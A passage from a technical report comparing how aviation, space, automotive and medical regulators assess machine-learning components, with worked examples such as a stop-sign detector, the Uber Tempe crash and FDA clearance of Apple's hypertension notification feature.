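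Paul and colleagues describe the redundancy as a simple example and don't claim that the system is ready for certification. They list open questions, including how to estimate a model's probability of failure and how to test whether data are representative. The probability of failure is decisive at level A, but the published test figure doesn't provide it, because it averages squared errors in distance and angle rather than measuring how often an aircraft would leave the runway. The example shows how to organise a safety argument for a critical learned component, but the evidence needed to complete that argument does not yet exist.

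### Approval in space

Spacecraft have no equivalent of airliner certification. The customer, often a space agency, usually decides which standards a supplier must meet and writes them into the contract. The ECSS Technical Authority approved the ECSS *Machine learning handbook* in November 2024 as supporting material for ECSS standards. But the handbook offers guidelines, and a supplier can't show compliance with them as it can with numbered requirements.

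ECSS is producing a new standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on machine-learning software engineering, verification and validation, according to its October 2025 document chart (ECSS, 2025). Until the standard is published, a customer who wants binding requirements has to select advice from the handbook and write it into the contract.

The European Space Agency has already flown low-risk machine-learning applications. Its small satellite Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, used a neural network to discard cloudy pictures before sending the rest to Earth, so a mistake could lose a picture but not endanger the satellite. ESA also has a project to develop methods for verifying machine-learning components that detect anomalies in satellite telemetry, navigate by camera or observe Earth. Navigation errors are the most serious of the three, because a wrong distance estimate near another spacecraft could cause a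 collision. The project is meant to help extend the handbook and lead to an industry-wide standard.

### The nine areas in aviation documents

The table compares Williams's headings with the aviation material. "Gap" means the subject is outside the document's scope or main activities, although other aviation rules may cover part of it.

| Area | ED-324/ARP6983 draft | EASA's proposal and concept papers | FAA's six characteristics and runway research |
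|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 Data partitioning | Covered | Covered | Covered: separate data for development and final checks |
| AI-2 Bias | Partly, through data quality | Covered, including unfair bias | Partly, through data completeness |
| AI-3 Test coverage | Partly, through verification | Covered | Partly, through data completeness |
| AI-4 Continuous validation | Gap | Covered | Gap |
| AI-5 Hallucination | Partly, as a limit on errors | Partly, as uncertainty in outputs | Partly, as expected error and confidence |
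| AI-6 Out-of-distribution inputs | Partly, as unintended behaviour | Covered | Covered: behaviour outside the domain, input filter |
| AI-7 Adversarial robustness | Gap: security is out of scope | Partly, through security guidance | Gap: the runway requirement covers only non-adversarial changes |
| AI-8 Explainability | Gap for users | Covered | Gap: an open question in the runway research |
| AI-9 Human-AI teaming | Gap: human factors are out of scope | Covered for Levels 1 and 2 | Gap |

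EASA's material covers the most areas, partly because its scope includes the people who use the system. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists EASA's ethics objectives, which also cover the risk that staff lose their skills. The Polish colonoscopy study illustrates this risk. An applicant using ED-324/ARP6983 would have to add requirements on security, the user's role and monitoring from other sources. The ECSS handbook is strongest on data, testing and the safety cage, and its stated scope does not mention attackers or users.

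Aviation does better on several subjects that Williams's headings omit. ARP4754 starts with hazard allocation, EASA requires an operational domain, and certification routinely includes configuration control. Configuration control could still become expensive for learned components. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects an impact analysis whenever the hardware or software that runs the model changes, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. Airliners often fly for 30 years, much longer than most graphics chips stay in production, so a manufacturer may have to repeat part of the approval for a model that has not changed.

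## Getting a component approved in road vehicles

A pedestrian detector in a car gets no approval of its own. Some authorities approve individual parts, such as lamps and tyres, as well as whole vehicles, but they assess a learned detector only as part of the system that uses it. Evidence about the detector is therefore part of a larger file. Some countries require the carmaker to show that file to an authority before selling the car, but United States federal law does not.

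### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

The European Union, Japan and many other countries use type approval. The manufacturer submits documents and sample vehicles, an authority checks them against the regulations, and the manufacturer may then sell every car built to the approved design. Many of these regulations come from a UN forum under a 1958 treaty. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN regulations bind the countries that apply them, which recognise one another's approvals.

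American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are legally binding. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars already on sale, investigate complaints and order a recall if a car breaks a standard or has a dangerous defect. Companies can fix many software defects with an over-the-air update, but this still legally counts as a recall.

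The American standards mostly predate automated driving. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a project that reviewed 81 of them to see how they apply to unconventional designs. As of May 2026, Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. A learned driving system can therefore reach American roads without a federal official seeing its test results, although some states require permits.

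Standards from bodies such as ISO are voluntary under both systems. In type approval, the manufacturer and the authority can use them as a shared way to organise evidence, but the authority judges the car against the regulation and can reject evidence that fully follows a standard. In the United States, following a standard may help a company show in court that it took reasonable care, but it does not protect the company from a recall if the car turns out to be dangerous.

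### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN forum adopted two sets of rules with the same technical core. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for the signatories of a 1998 treaty, which include the United States, China and Canada. The global regulation is not directly binding. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory should start the process of adopting all or part of it, or give written reasons why it cannot.

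Regulation 185 will probably enter into force in late January 2027. Under the treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to enter into force sooner, within about a month.

The rules cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including those that return control to a driver at its limits. They require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after release. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explains that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail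 criteria.

In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir calls the approach technology neutral. The approach suits algorithm-agnostic requirements well, but the manufacturer must turn "competent and careful" into a miss rate, and the authority must decide whether that rate is low enough. Some requirements in Regulation 185 also have no matching provisions for assessing them, according to a British paper on GlobalAutoRegs.

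Ordinary driver assistance falls under separate rules. The same pedestrian detector could need to pass fixed track tests as part of emergency braking in one car, and need a safety case as part of a driverless system in another. Track tests are easier to judge than safety cases but cover few conditions. For example, a detector that works only in daylight can do very well in daytime tests. In November 2026, the UN group on emergency braking agreed that night tests with pedestrians are a priority, and GlobalAutoRegs gives September 2028 as the planned date for the new rules to take effect.

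### Four documents, four kinds of failure

Neither legal route explains how to build the evidence. Manufacturers can draw on four documents on different ways a car can be unsafe. The questions for the three ISO documents come from *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025). The examples are invented.

| Document | Question | Example of a failure |
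|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Does the car correctly implement the specified function? | A memory fault corrupts the detector's parameters |
| ISO 21448 | Is the specified function safe enough? | The detector works as built but misses a person against a low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Can people trust the AI system's decisions? | The training data contained hardly anyone against a low sun |
| UL 4600 | Does the safety case for the whole vehicle hold up? | The case assumes that radar will catch such people, without evidence |

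The second and third examples describe the same accident. ISO 21448 has engineers look for conditions in which a function becomes unsafe even though nothing has malfunctioned, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on what to do about the data and the model. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists subjects that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set minimum performance levels for the vehicle.

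### What carried over from ISO 26262

Before ISO/PAS 8800, engineers had to work out for themselves which parts of ISO 26262 still applied to a learned component. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) assessed the 83 software methods in Part 6 of the standard. It identified two obstacles, the lack of a specification and a network that people cannot interpret, and calculated how many methods would remain usable despite each one, counting highly recommended methods twice.

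| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

"Verification" here means checks such as inspections and walkthroughs, in which an engineer goes through the design or code. Most of these need a readable implementation, so they did not apply to machine-learning components. Nearly all the testing methods did apply, provided there was a specification to test against. Architectural methods for tolerating faults also remained useful.

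A pedestrian detector usually has both problems. The table does not cover that case, but the shares can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, which is 26% for verification and 52% for testing. Salay and Czarnecki proposed recovering some of the loss by writing partial specifications and setting dataset requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800 has largely replaced this advice. It keeps ISO 26262 for hardware faults and ordinary programming mistakes, along with four ways of choosing test cases: analysing the requirements, grouping equivalent inputs, trying values at the limits, and guessing likely errors from experience. For the learned part, it sets out a separate lifecycle and calls for a project-specific assurance case. Joyce and colleagues quote its statement that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Two companies can therefore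 follow the document and produce evidence of very different strength.

The next edition of ISO 26262 may narrow the gap. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) describes plans, now almost three years old, to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and extend an annex on the subject. The timing is also uncertain. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) puts the formal draft in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028, but ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026) lists Part 8 as a formal draft from October 2026, a year earlier. A project that starts now will probably stay under the 2018 edition, because ISO's *WD 26262-7.2* exempts systems already in development when the new edition is published.

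### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example of the lifecycle. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, takes a learned component that finds traffic signs in camera images for a self-driving car. Richard Hawkins also led the work on AMLAS, and the two methods are much alike. The example builds the assurance argument in five parts:

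1. The safety requirements given to the component suit the vehicle.
2. The requirements on the model capture those safety requirements.
3. The data are suitable.
4. The developers chose and trained the model for good, recorded reasons.
5. Independent tests show that the model meets its requirements.

**The component's requirements.** The vehicle's safety analysis sets a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers convert this into a limit per sign and then per picture, allowing for how many signs the car passes, how many pictures it takes of each and how far it needs to stop. Three requirements follow:

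- The component shall correctly detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of pictures taken within 80 metres of the sign.
- Where there is no stop sign, it shall not detect one, "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It shall place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

All three requirements are algorithm-agnostic. The second is ambiguous because it could be read as banning only false reports made with more than 99% confidence. A clearer version would be: "In more than 99% of pictures without a stop sign, the component shall report none." Even this version allows a false report about every ten seconds at ten pictures a second, so the software that decides when to brake has to wait for several detections, as Pai's aircraft warning system does.

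Hawkins combines the three limits into one measure, mean average precision, and requires the model to score at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold makes it report more signs, but usually also adds false reports. Average precision is the mean precision across every share of real signs found, from 0 to 100%, with precision set to zero for any share the detector can't reach. A report counts as correct only if the model's box overlaps the true box closely enough.

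Hawkins notes that developers have to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the three original requirements. A threshold of 0.90 would be hard to justify this way. A detector that finds 90% of the stop signs in the test pictures, never finds the rest and makes no false reports would pass with an average precision of 0.90, but it would fall short of the 95% that the car needs. It is safer to compare models with the combined measure and test the three original limits separately.

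A second requirement on the model extends the 0.90 to four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

The developers start with about 52,000 pictures of German road signs in 43 classes and set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. Because the car is for British roads, they remove signs that Britain does not use. The dataset still lacks British signs that Germany does not use, and the UK regulations named in the requirements define far more than 43 signs.

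Another requirement is that the dataset include examples of every viable combination of conditions. The listed conditions can be combined in 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728, ways. One picture of each combination for each of 43 classes would take about 74,000 pictures, more than the whole dataset contains. Fewer would be needed because some combinations can't occur, but one picture of each would still be weak evidence. The developers find too few pictures with heavy rain and add synthetic pictures to the dataset, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple formulas for fog.

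They also have too few examples of warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so they merge these signs into one class. This balances the data but changes the task, since the component can no longer tell a deer sign from another animal sign. That may be harmless, but the vehicle's safety team should decide whether it is.

**The model.** The developers choose YOLO, a common type of neural network for finding objects, and start from a network previously used in a self-driving truck. They train many candidates, keep those that meet the requirements on the internal test data, and select one for its balance between missed signs and false detections. They log each decision and the reason for it. If they later switched to another type of model, they would have to rewrite this part of the argument but not the three requirements on the component.

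People who took no part in development assemble the verification data. They add extreme conditions and combinations that were difficult for human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. One test gradually adds artificial haze to the pictures, and the chosen model's average precision stays at 0.9 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

That number means little to a driver or a regulator until someone converts it into metres of visibility. Another goal of the example is to show that the component is no worse than a competent driver at spotting stop signs in fog, which would require testing drivers on the same pictures. If "high" fog is thicker than a setting of 0.5, the model fails its requirement in those conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 then requires developers to report the limit to the team responsible for the vehicle, who could keep the car out of such fog.

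Hawkins presents a single pass through the lifecycle and expects a real project to repeat it many times. The example is most useful for showing where each piece of evidence belongs. Its numbers have problems, which a company would repeat by copying them.

### A death in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car's perception software used machine learning to classify objects. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* in 2019.

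The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still several times its stopping distance away. But it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier movement data, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The Board found that the immediate cause was that the safety operator was looking at a phone instead of watching the road.

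The perception failure bears most directly on test coverage (AI-3). A list of test conditions that included people crossing the road away from pedestrian crossings, some pushing bicycles, would probably have exposed it. Measuring classification accuracy alone might not have, because the fatal step was what the software did after it reclassified the object. A better requirement would be: "The system shall brake for any solid object that it predicts it will hit, whatever class it assigns, and shall keep the object's recorded movement when the class changes." The operator's role belongs under human-AI teaming (AI-9).

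### What regulators have not settled

The stop-sign example assumes that the car has a separate stop-sign detector. Some companies now use end-to-end systems, in which one model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Engineers can't set a limit on missed signs per picture for such a system, so they have to set requirements for the car's behaviour, such as how often it fails to stop at a stop sign. Investigators also have no separate detector to check when they look for the cause of a crash.

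In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed that the UN group identify the issues with such systems and consider requirements specific to them. Under the group's terms of reference, its proposals must be technology neutral, so it may have to word any requirements to cover every kind of system. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029.

According to a complaint recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, authorities also lack a frame of reference for auditing how a company develops AI. A UN group is writing a reference document. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) shows that the document was unfinished in mid-2026 and the group wanted until June 2027 to complete it.

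The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system under which authorities would assess how a company handles data, training, testing and changes. The proposal is meant to avoid separate test procedures for AI and new approvals for model updates. Auditing the process makes sense, but an update made under a good process can still produce a worse model. An earlier, stricter UN draft from 2023, also described by GlobalAutoRegs, stated that updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification.

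British officials have raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could have it assessed once and sell it to several carmakers. This would be the closest thing to approval of a learned component. But camera height and brakes vary between cars, so the officials still envisage validation in the vehicle. They also warn that legal responsibility could become unclear.

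### The nine areas in automotive documents

The table uses Williams's headings. "Gap" means the document or worked example does not address the subject directly, although a company could still cover it in its safety case.

| Area | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 and the BSI example | UN automated-driving rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 Data partitioning | Gap | Covered | Gap: the Dutch proposal would address data |
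| AI-2 Bias | Partly, as a performance limitation | Partly: balance between signs, not groups of people | Gap |
| AI-3 Test coverage | Partly, through scenarios | Covered | Covered: simulation, track and road tests |
| AI-4 Continuous validation | Partly, through field monitoring | Partly: the example ends before release | Covered |
| AI-5 Hallucination | Partly, as a performance limitation | Covered, as false detections | Partly, through driving performance |
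| AI-6 Out-of-distribution inputs | Partly, through the search for unknown hazards | Partly: software rejects poor images | Partly, through safe fallback |
| AI-7 Adversarial robustness | Gap | Gap: the example tests only natural changes | Partly, through cyber security |
| AI-8 Explainability | Gap | Partly: records of design decisions | Partly, through recorded driving data |
| AI-9 Human-AI teaming | Partly, through foreseeable misuse | Gap | Covered |

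UL 4600 covers most of these subjects but leaves the company to set the limits, so it can show that a requirement is missing without supplying one.

The UN rules are strongest on what happens after release and on the person in the car. Five parties, including Canada and Norway, want stricter rules on handovers. Their proposals in GlobalAutoRegs would require warnings to get stronger if the driver does not respond, and the car to bring itself to a safe state if too little time remains for a handover. The takeover experiments support both proposals.

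The European Commission has tested whether monitoring simple measurements can give early warning of danger. In a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The recordings are of human drivers, so manufacturers would have to check that the measure also works for automated vehicles, which may crash for different reasons.

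Simulation has become easier to assess too. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported a new ISO standard for showing that virtual test results can be trusted. Adversarial robustness still needs requirements from elsewhere, because automotive cyber security rules deal mainly with people breaking into a vehicle's electronics rather than attacks made without touching the car, such as putting a misleading sticker on a stop sign.

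## Getting a component approved as part of a medical device

Medical regulators, like car regulators, assess a learned component only as part of a product. The product may be just an app, with little else around the component. What the manufacturer must prove depends on the purpose it states for the product and the harm that errors could cause.

### One network, several intended uses

The intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what a device does, which patients it is for, who uses it and in what setting. Much like an operational design domain, it determines which cases the test data must represent.

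The FDA's slides for its advisers on software that analyses skin lesions list three kinds of user (dermatologists, other health professionals and lay people) and two tasks (judging a particular lesion and checking whether any lesion is suspicious). One network could serve every combination, but evidence for one would not cover the others. For example, a lay user may photograph every freckle, while a doctor shows the software lesions that already look worrying, so cancers will be rarer among the lay user's photos and a larger share of the alarms will be false.

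In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device. One condition for this exclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. This condition would be hard to meet with a deep neural network.

### The American routes

Most low-risk devices in Class I need no review before sale. For the rest, there are three main routes:

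| Route | Usual case | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Class II, with a comparable device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, its predicate |
| De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, plus special controls for this type where needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
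| Premarket approval | Class III | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical studies, shows that this device is safe and effective |

A De Novo decision also affects later products. In its decision on a glucose monitor, for example, the FDA lists measures against each identified risk and establishes special controls. Later devices of the same type can use the 510(k) route if they meet those controls.

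Equivalence does not require the same kind of algorithm. Under FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a device that uses machine learning can be equivalent to one without AI. The two must have the same intended use, and the machine-learning device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

A device type can also change class. In March 2026, the FDA moved software-aided devices that help trained physicians diagnose skin cancer from Class III to Class II. New devices of this type can now use the 510(k) route, with special controls, although the cancers are as dangerous as before.

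### The European route

The European Union has no central equivalent of the FDA for devices. Manufacturers of most Class I products declare conformity themselves. For higher classes, they hire a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical file, which includes a clinical evaluation. It examines the file of every Class III device, but only a sample of the files for many devices in Classes IIa and IIb. If it issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. The notified body then returns for regular audits.

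In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa by default. It moves up to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or an irreversible decline. A skin-cancer detector could therefore be in a higher class in Europe than in the United States. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for many of these products.

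Outsiders can usually learn less about a European device. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices. Many machine-learning devices in Classes IIa and IIb therefore have none.

### Managing the risk and the software

Manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic use ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. For an app that judges photographs of moles, the process would run roughly as follows:

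1. State the intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as photographing a mole through a dirty lens.
2. Trace how a hazard leads to harm. The app calls a melanoma harmless, the user puts off seeing a doctor, and the cancer spreads.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and compare the result with limits set in advance.
4. Reduce the risk, preferably through the design itself, then through protective measures, and only then through warnings. The app could stop giving the answer "harmless", reject blurred pictures, or tell users to see a doctor about any mole that changes.
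5. Check that these controls work, judge the total remaining risk, and keep collecting information after release.

The manufacturer sets the limits in step 3, and ISO 14971 has no counterpart to aviation's table of probabilities. If a risk stays above its limit and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, the standard lets the manufacturer weigh it against the medical benefit.

AAMI, an American association that develops standards for medical technology, extended this process to machine learning in its guidance CR34971. The steps stay the same, but the guidance prompts manufacturers to look for hazards a conventional analysis could miss, such as unsuitable data, bias, people trusting the output too much, and models that change after release. The FDA's draft recommends both documents.

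IEC 62304, which covers the software lifecycle, requires manufacturers to plan development, write requirements, design and test the software, control versions, and investigate problems after release. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, Class B could contribute to a minor injury, and Class C could contribute to a serious injury or death. The higher classes need more detailed design and testing.

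IEC 62304 fits the code around a model well but not the model itself, because it has no requirements for training data. The standard has a category for software whose development history is unknown. A manufacturer could put another company's trained network in this category, state what the network has to do, and check the supplier's published list of known faults. But that list could never be close to complete, because the network's errors are spread across inputs nobody has tried.

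### What the FDA wants in a submission

The FDA issued its draft guidance in January 2025 and has not finalised it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is a top priority for the 12 months from October 2026. The final version will still only make recommendations, so manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

| Subject | What the draft recommends |
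|---|---|
| Data | Describe sources, sites, dates, sizes, cleaning and labelling. Keep test data away from developers, and in general take them from other sites than the training data |
| Subgroups | Report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment |
| Uncertainty | Give confidence intervals, and describe the uncertainty in the reference answers. Where feasible, test whether repeated measurements agree |
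| Labelling | Disclose the use of AI, the inputs, the meaning of outputs, the data, the measured performance and all known limitations |
| Monitoring | Explain how the manufacturer will detect changes in patients, inputs or performance, respond to them and tell users |

These recommendations apply to any type of model. The draft also recommends describing each model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one, and that part of the file has to change whenever the algorithm does.

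The FDA suggests that three geographically diverse American sites may be enough for clinical testing, which is a small sample of hospitals. If one hospital in ten has a scanner on which the model fails, three hospitals chosen at random will all lack that scanner 73% of the time. The advice on subgroups is also fairly weak. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a group needs enough patients from that group to support the claim statistically, but otherwise it needs only "reasonable numbers".

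The largest gap in the requirements is monitoring after release. The FDA acknowledges that testing before release may not fully control the risks of a machine-learning device, yet it generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k). It can, however, require monitoring as a special control in a De Novo decision or as a condition of premarket approval.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its ten final principles in January 2025 as IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). They cover representative data, separate test sets, the joint performance of person and model, and monitoring after release, among other subjects. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call them practically identical to principles that the United States, Britain and Canada issued in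 2021. The principles work well as a checklist, but they don't set a threshold for passing. A follow-up draft from April 2026, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), links them to stages of a device's life and adds lists of common metrics and labelling elements.

### A watch that looks for high blood pressure

The FDA cleared Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature through the 510(k) route in September 2025. According to the summary that the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, the software uses the Apple Watch's optical pulse sensor to look for patterns that suggest high blood pressure, and notifies the wearer if it finds them. It does not diagnose hypertension or measure blood pressure. Apple intends it for adults aged 22 and over who are not pregnant and have not been diagnosed with hypertension.

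The predicate is Viz HCM, hospital software that analyses electrocardiograms for signs of a heart-muscle disease. Apple's product and Viz HCM have different sensors, users and target diseases. Apple argued, and the FDA agreed, that each looks for signs of a single cardiovascular condition and refers people for further tests, and that the existing special controls were enough to evaluate the differences.

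A deep-learning model first learned general features of the pulse signal from the unlabelled data of more than 86,000 people. Apple then trained a simple linear model on top of it with data from over 9,800 people who had also measured their blood pressure. Developers split the data into four sets, with no person in more than one, and ran the locked model on the last set to check for overfitting.

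The clinical study enrolled 2,229 people, who wore a watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home. Of these, 1,863 provided enough data for the main analysis.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: people with hypertension who got an alert | 41.2% | 37.2% to 45.3% |
| Sensitivity for the more severe stage 2 | 53.7% | 47.7% to 59.7% |
| Specificity: people without hypertension who got no alert | 92.3% | 90.6% to 93.7% |

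In a group of 1,000 people with the study's 31.4% rate of hypertension, the feature would correctly alert about 129 people, miss 185 and falsely alert 53. About 71% of alerts would be right. But 23% of the 818 people without an alert would have hypertension, compared with 31% of the whole group. According to the University of Pennsylvania, a research letter in JAMA that used nationally representative data also concluded that the absence of an alert provides little reassurance.

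Apple also followed people over two years, in six separate 30-day periods. Long-term specificity was 86.4% among 187 people without hypertension, which presumably means about 14% got at least one false alert. If false alerts occurred at random at the main study's rate, about 38% would have had one after six periods. The same people therefore seem to get false alerts repeatedly. The same may be true of missed cases, so wearing the watch for longer may not help much.

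### Reading the subgroup results

Apple reports subgroup results as ratios, adjusted for differences in age, sex, weight, race and blood pressure. The feature's sensitivity for hypertension in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, and its sensitivity in people with a body mass index of 30 or less was 0.67 times that in heavier people. Apple judged these differences clinically acceptable because older and heavier people are at higher risk.

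The summary's results do not show that performance for Asian participants was "on par" with that for others after adjustment, as it concludes. Adjusted sensitivity was 1.42 times as high for non-Asian participants as for Asian participants, and the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.35, is too wide to show equal performance. Sensitivity was also 1.41 times as high for Hispanic participants as for others. The text does not discuss this difference, although its confidence interval excludes 1.

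The American summary gives no patient counts or separate sensitivity figures for any subgroup, so readers can't investigate further. It also omits the performance goals that the feature exceeded. PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026), from Japan's device regulator, lists the goals for the same study as 30% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity. The sensitivity result cleared its goal easily, but the lower end of the specificity interval cleared its goal by only 0.6 percentage points. Someone who read only the American summary would not know that a feature could miss more than half of all cases and still pass comfortably.

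The PMDA also gives the counts behind the percentages. They show that, among people with insufficient data, Apple counted the 15 with hypertension as missed cases and left the 68 without it out of the specificity calculation. Both choices are cautious, and publishing them would have strengthened the American summary.

Set against Williams's nine areas, the American summary looks like this:

| Area | Evidence in the public summary |
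|---|---|
| AI-1 Data partitioning | Documented: four sets with no shared participants, though without the size of each |
| AI-2 Bias | Documented, but only as ratios |
| AI-3 Test coverage | Partly: home use over 30 days, with no breakdown by conditions such as exercise |
| AI-4 Continuous validation | Partly: the two-year study and an authorised change plan, but no plan for monitoring performance in the field |
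| AI-5 Hallucination | Partly, as false alerts |
| AI-6 Out-of-distribution inputs | Partly: the software checks signal quality and gives no alert when data are insufficient |
| AI-7 Adversarial robustness | Left out, apart from a general statement on cybersecurity |
| AI-8 Explainability | Left out |
| AI-9 Human-AI teaming | Partly: usability tests, without their results |

Where the table has a gap, a doctor or patient can't check whether Apple did any work on the subject, but the FDA may have seen much more in the confidential submission.

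### Why a device may miss so many cases

An aircraft component that missed 59% of the events it was supposed to detect would have little chance of approval. Medical regulators can accept that miss rate because they compare the device with what would happen to patients without it. Those patients are already at risk of the disease, so a device that finds some cases may be much better than no device.

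DermaSensor is a handheld device that helps doctors decide whether to refer a patient to a dermatologist. The FDA (2024) authorised it through the De Novo route for physicians without training in skin cancer to use on lesions they already find suspicious. In a study of 1,579 lesions, 224 of them malignant, its manufacturer reports a sensitivity of 95.5% for the device and 83.0% for the physicians. The device therefore missed about 10 cancers and the physicians about 38. The device's specificity was only 20.7%, so it also flagged about 1,075 harmless lesions.

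A false alarm leads to a referral and perhaps a biopsy, while a missed melanoma can be fatal, so accepting more false alarms to miss fewer melanomas may be worthwhile. There is a limit, however. Dermatology Times describes an earlier device, later discontinued, whose 10% specificity led to unnecessary biopsies. The DermaSensor figures also compare the device alone with physicians alone, and the mammography experiments are a reason not to assume that a physician using the device would do as well as the device itself.

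The benefit of Apple's feature depends on how people behave. Suppose 30% of people with hypertension would have had their blood pressure checked soon anyway. Of the 129 people the feature correctly alerts, about 90 would not have had that check. If half of those 90 act on the alert, 45 more people learn that they have hypertension. Of the 185 people the feature misses, about 55 would have had a check, and some may now skip it because the watch found nothing. The feature would do more harm than good only if more than 45 of those 55 skipped it. That seems unlikely, but the clinical study can't confirm it because it measured detection, not behaviour. Apple's protection against false reassurance is a notice that people may have hypertension even if they get no alert, and ISO 14971 treats warnings as the weakest kind of risk control.

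This reasoning suits devices that look for disease, but not every medical device. If a learned controller in a ventilator fails, it can kill a patient whom a conventional ventilator would have kept alive. It therefore makes sense to compare it with the conventional ventilator, and the tolerable failure rate is then much closer to aviation's.

### Generative models and a purpose that will not stay fixed

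All of this evidence depends on a stated use from which testers can draw cases, but users can put a generative model to a new use without any change to its software. Suppose a hospital buys a language model to summarise patient records, and a doctor types, "Does this look like cancer?" The product is now helping with diagnosis, for which nobody has tested it. There is also no obvious population of questions to sample at random, so a measured error rate has no clear meaning.

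In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering a "competency-based approach" that resembles how doctors are evaluated, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The FDA stresses on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

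Examining a model the way doctors are examined would solve part of the problem, because an exam can sample a broad field without listing every possible question. But a doctor who passes has also trained under supervision for years, and examiners know from long experience which mistakes doctors make. A model may answer the hardest exam questions correctly and then miss an allergy on the first page of a record, so the exam would have to include many ordinary tasks.

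Until the FDA settles on an approach, a manufacturer can restrict what the product does. With invented numbers, a requirement for the record summariser could be:

> An independent team of clinicians shall write 300 requests outside the component's intended use and shall not show them to the developers. The component shall decline all 300. It shall also complete at least 95% of 1,000 requests within its intended use.

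The test result applies only to the kinds of request the clinicians thought of. Users who want a diagnosis may rephrase the question until they get one, so the test should include repeated attempts.

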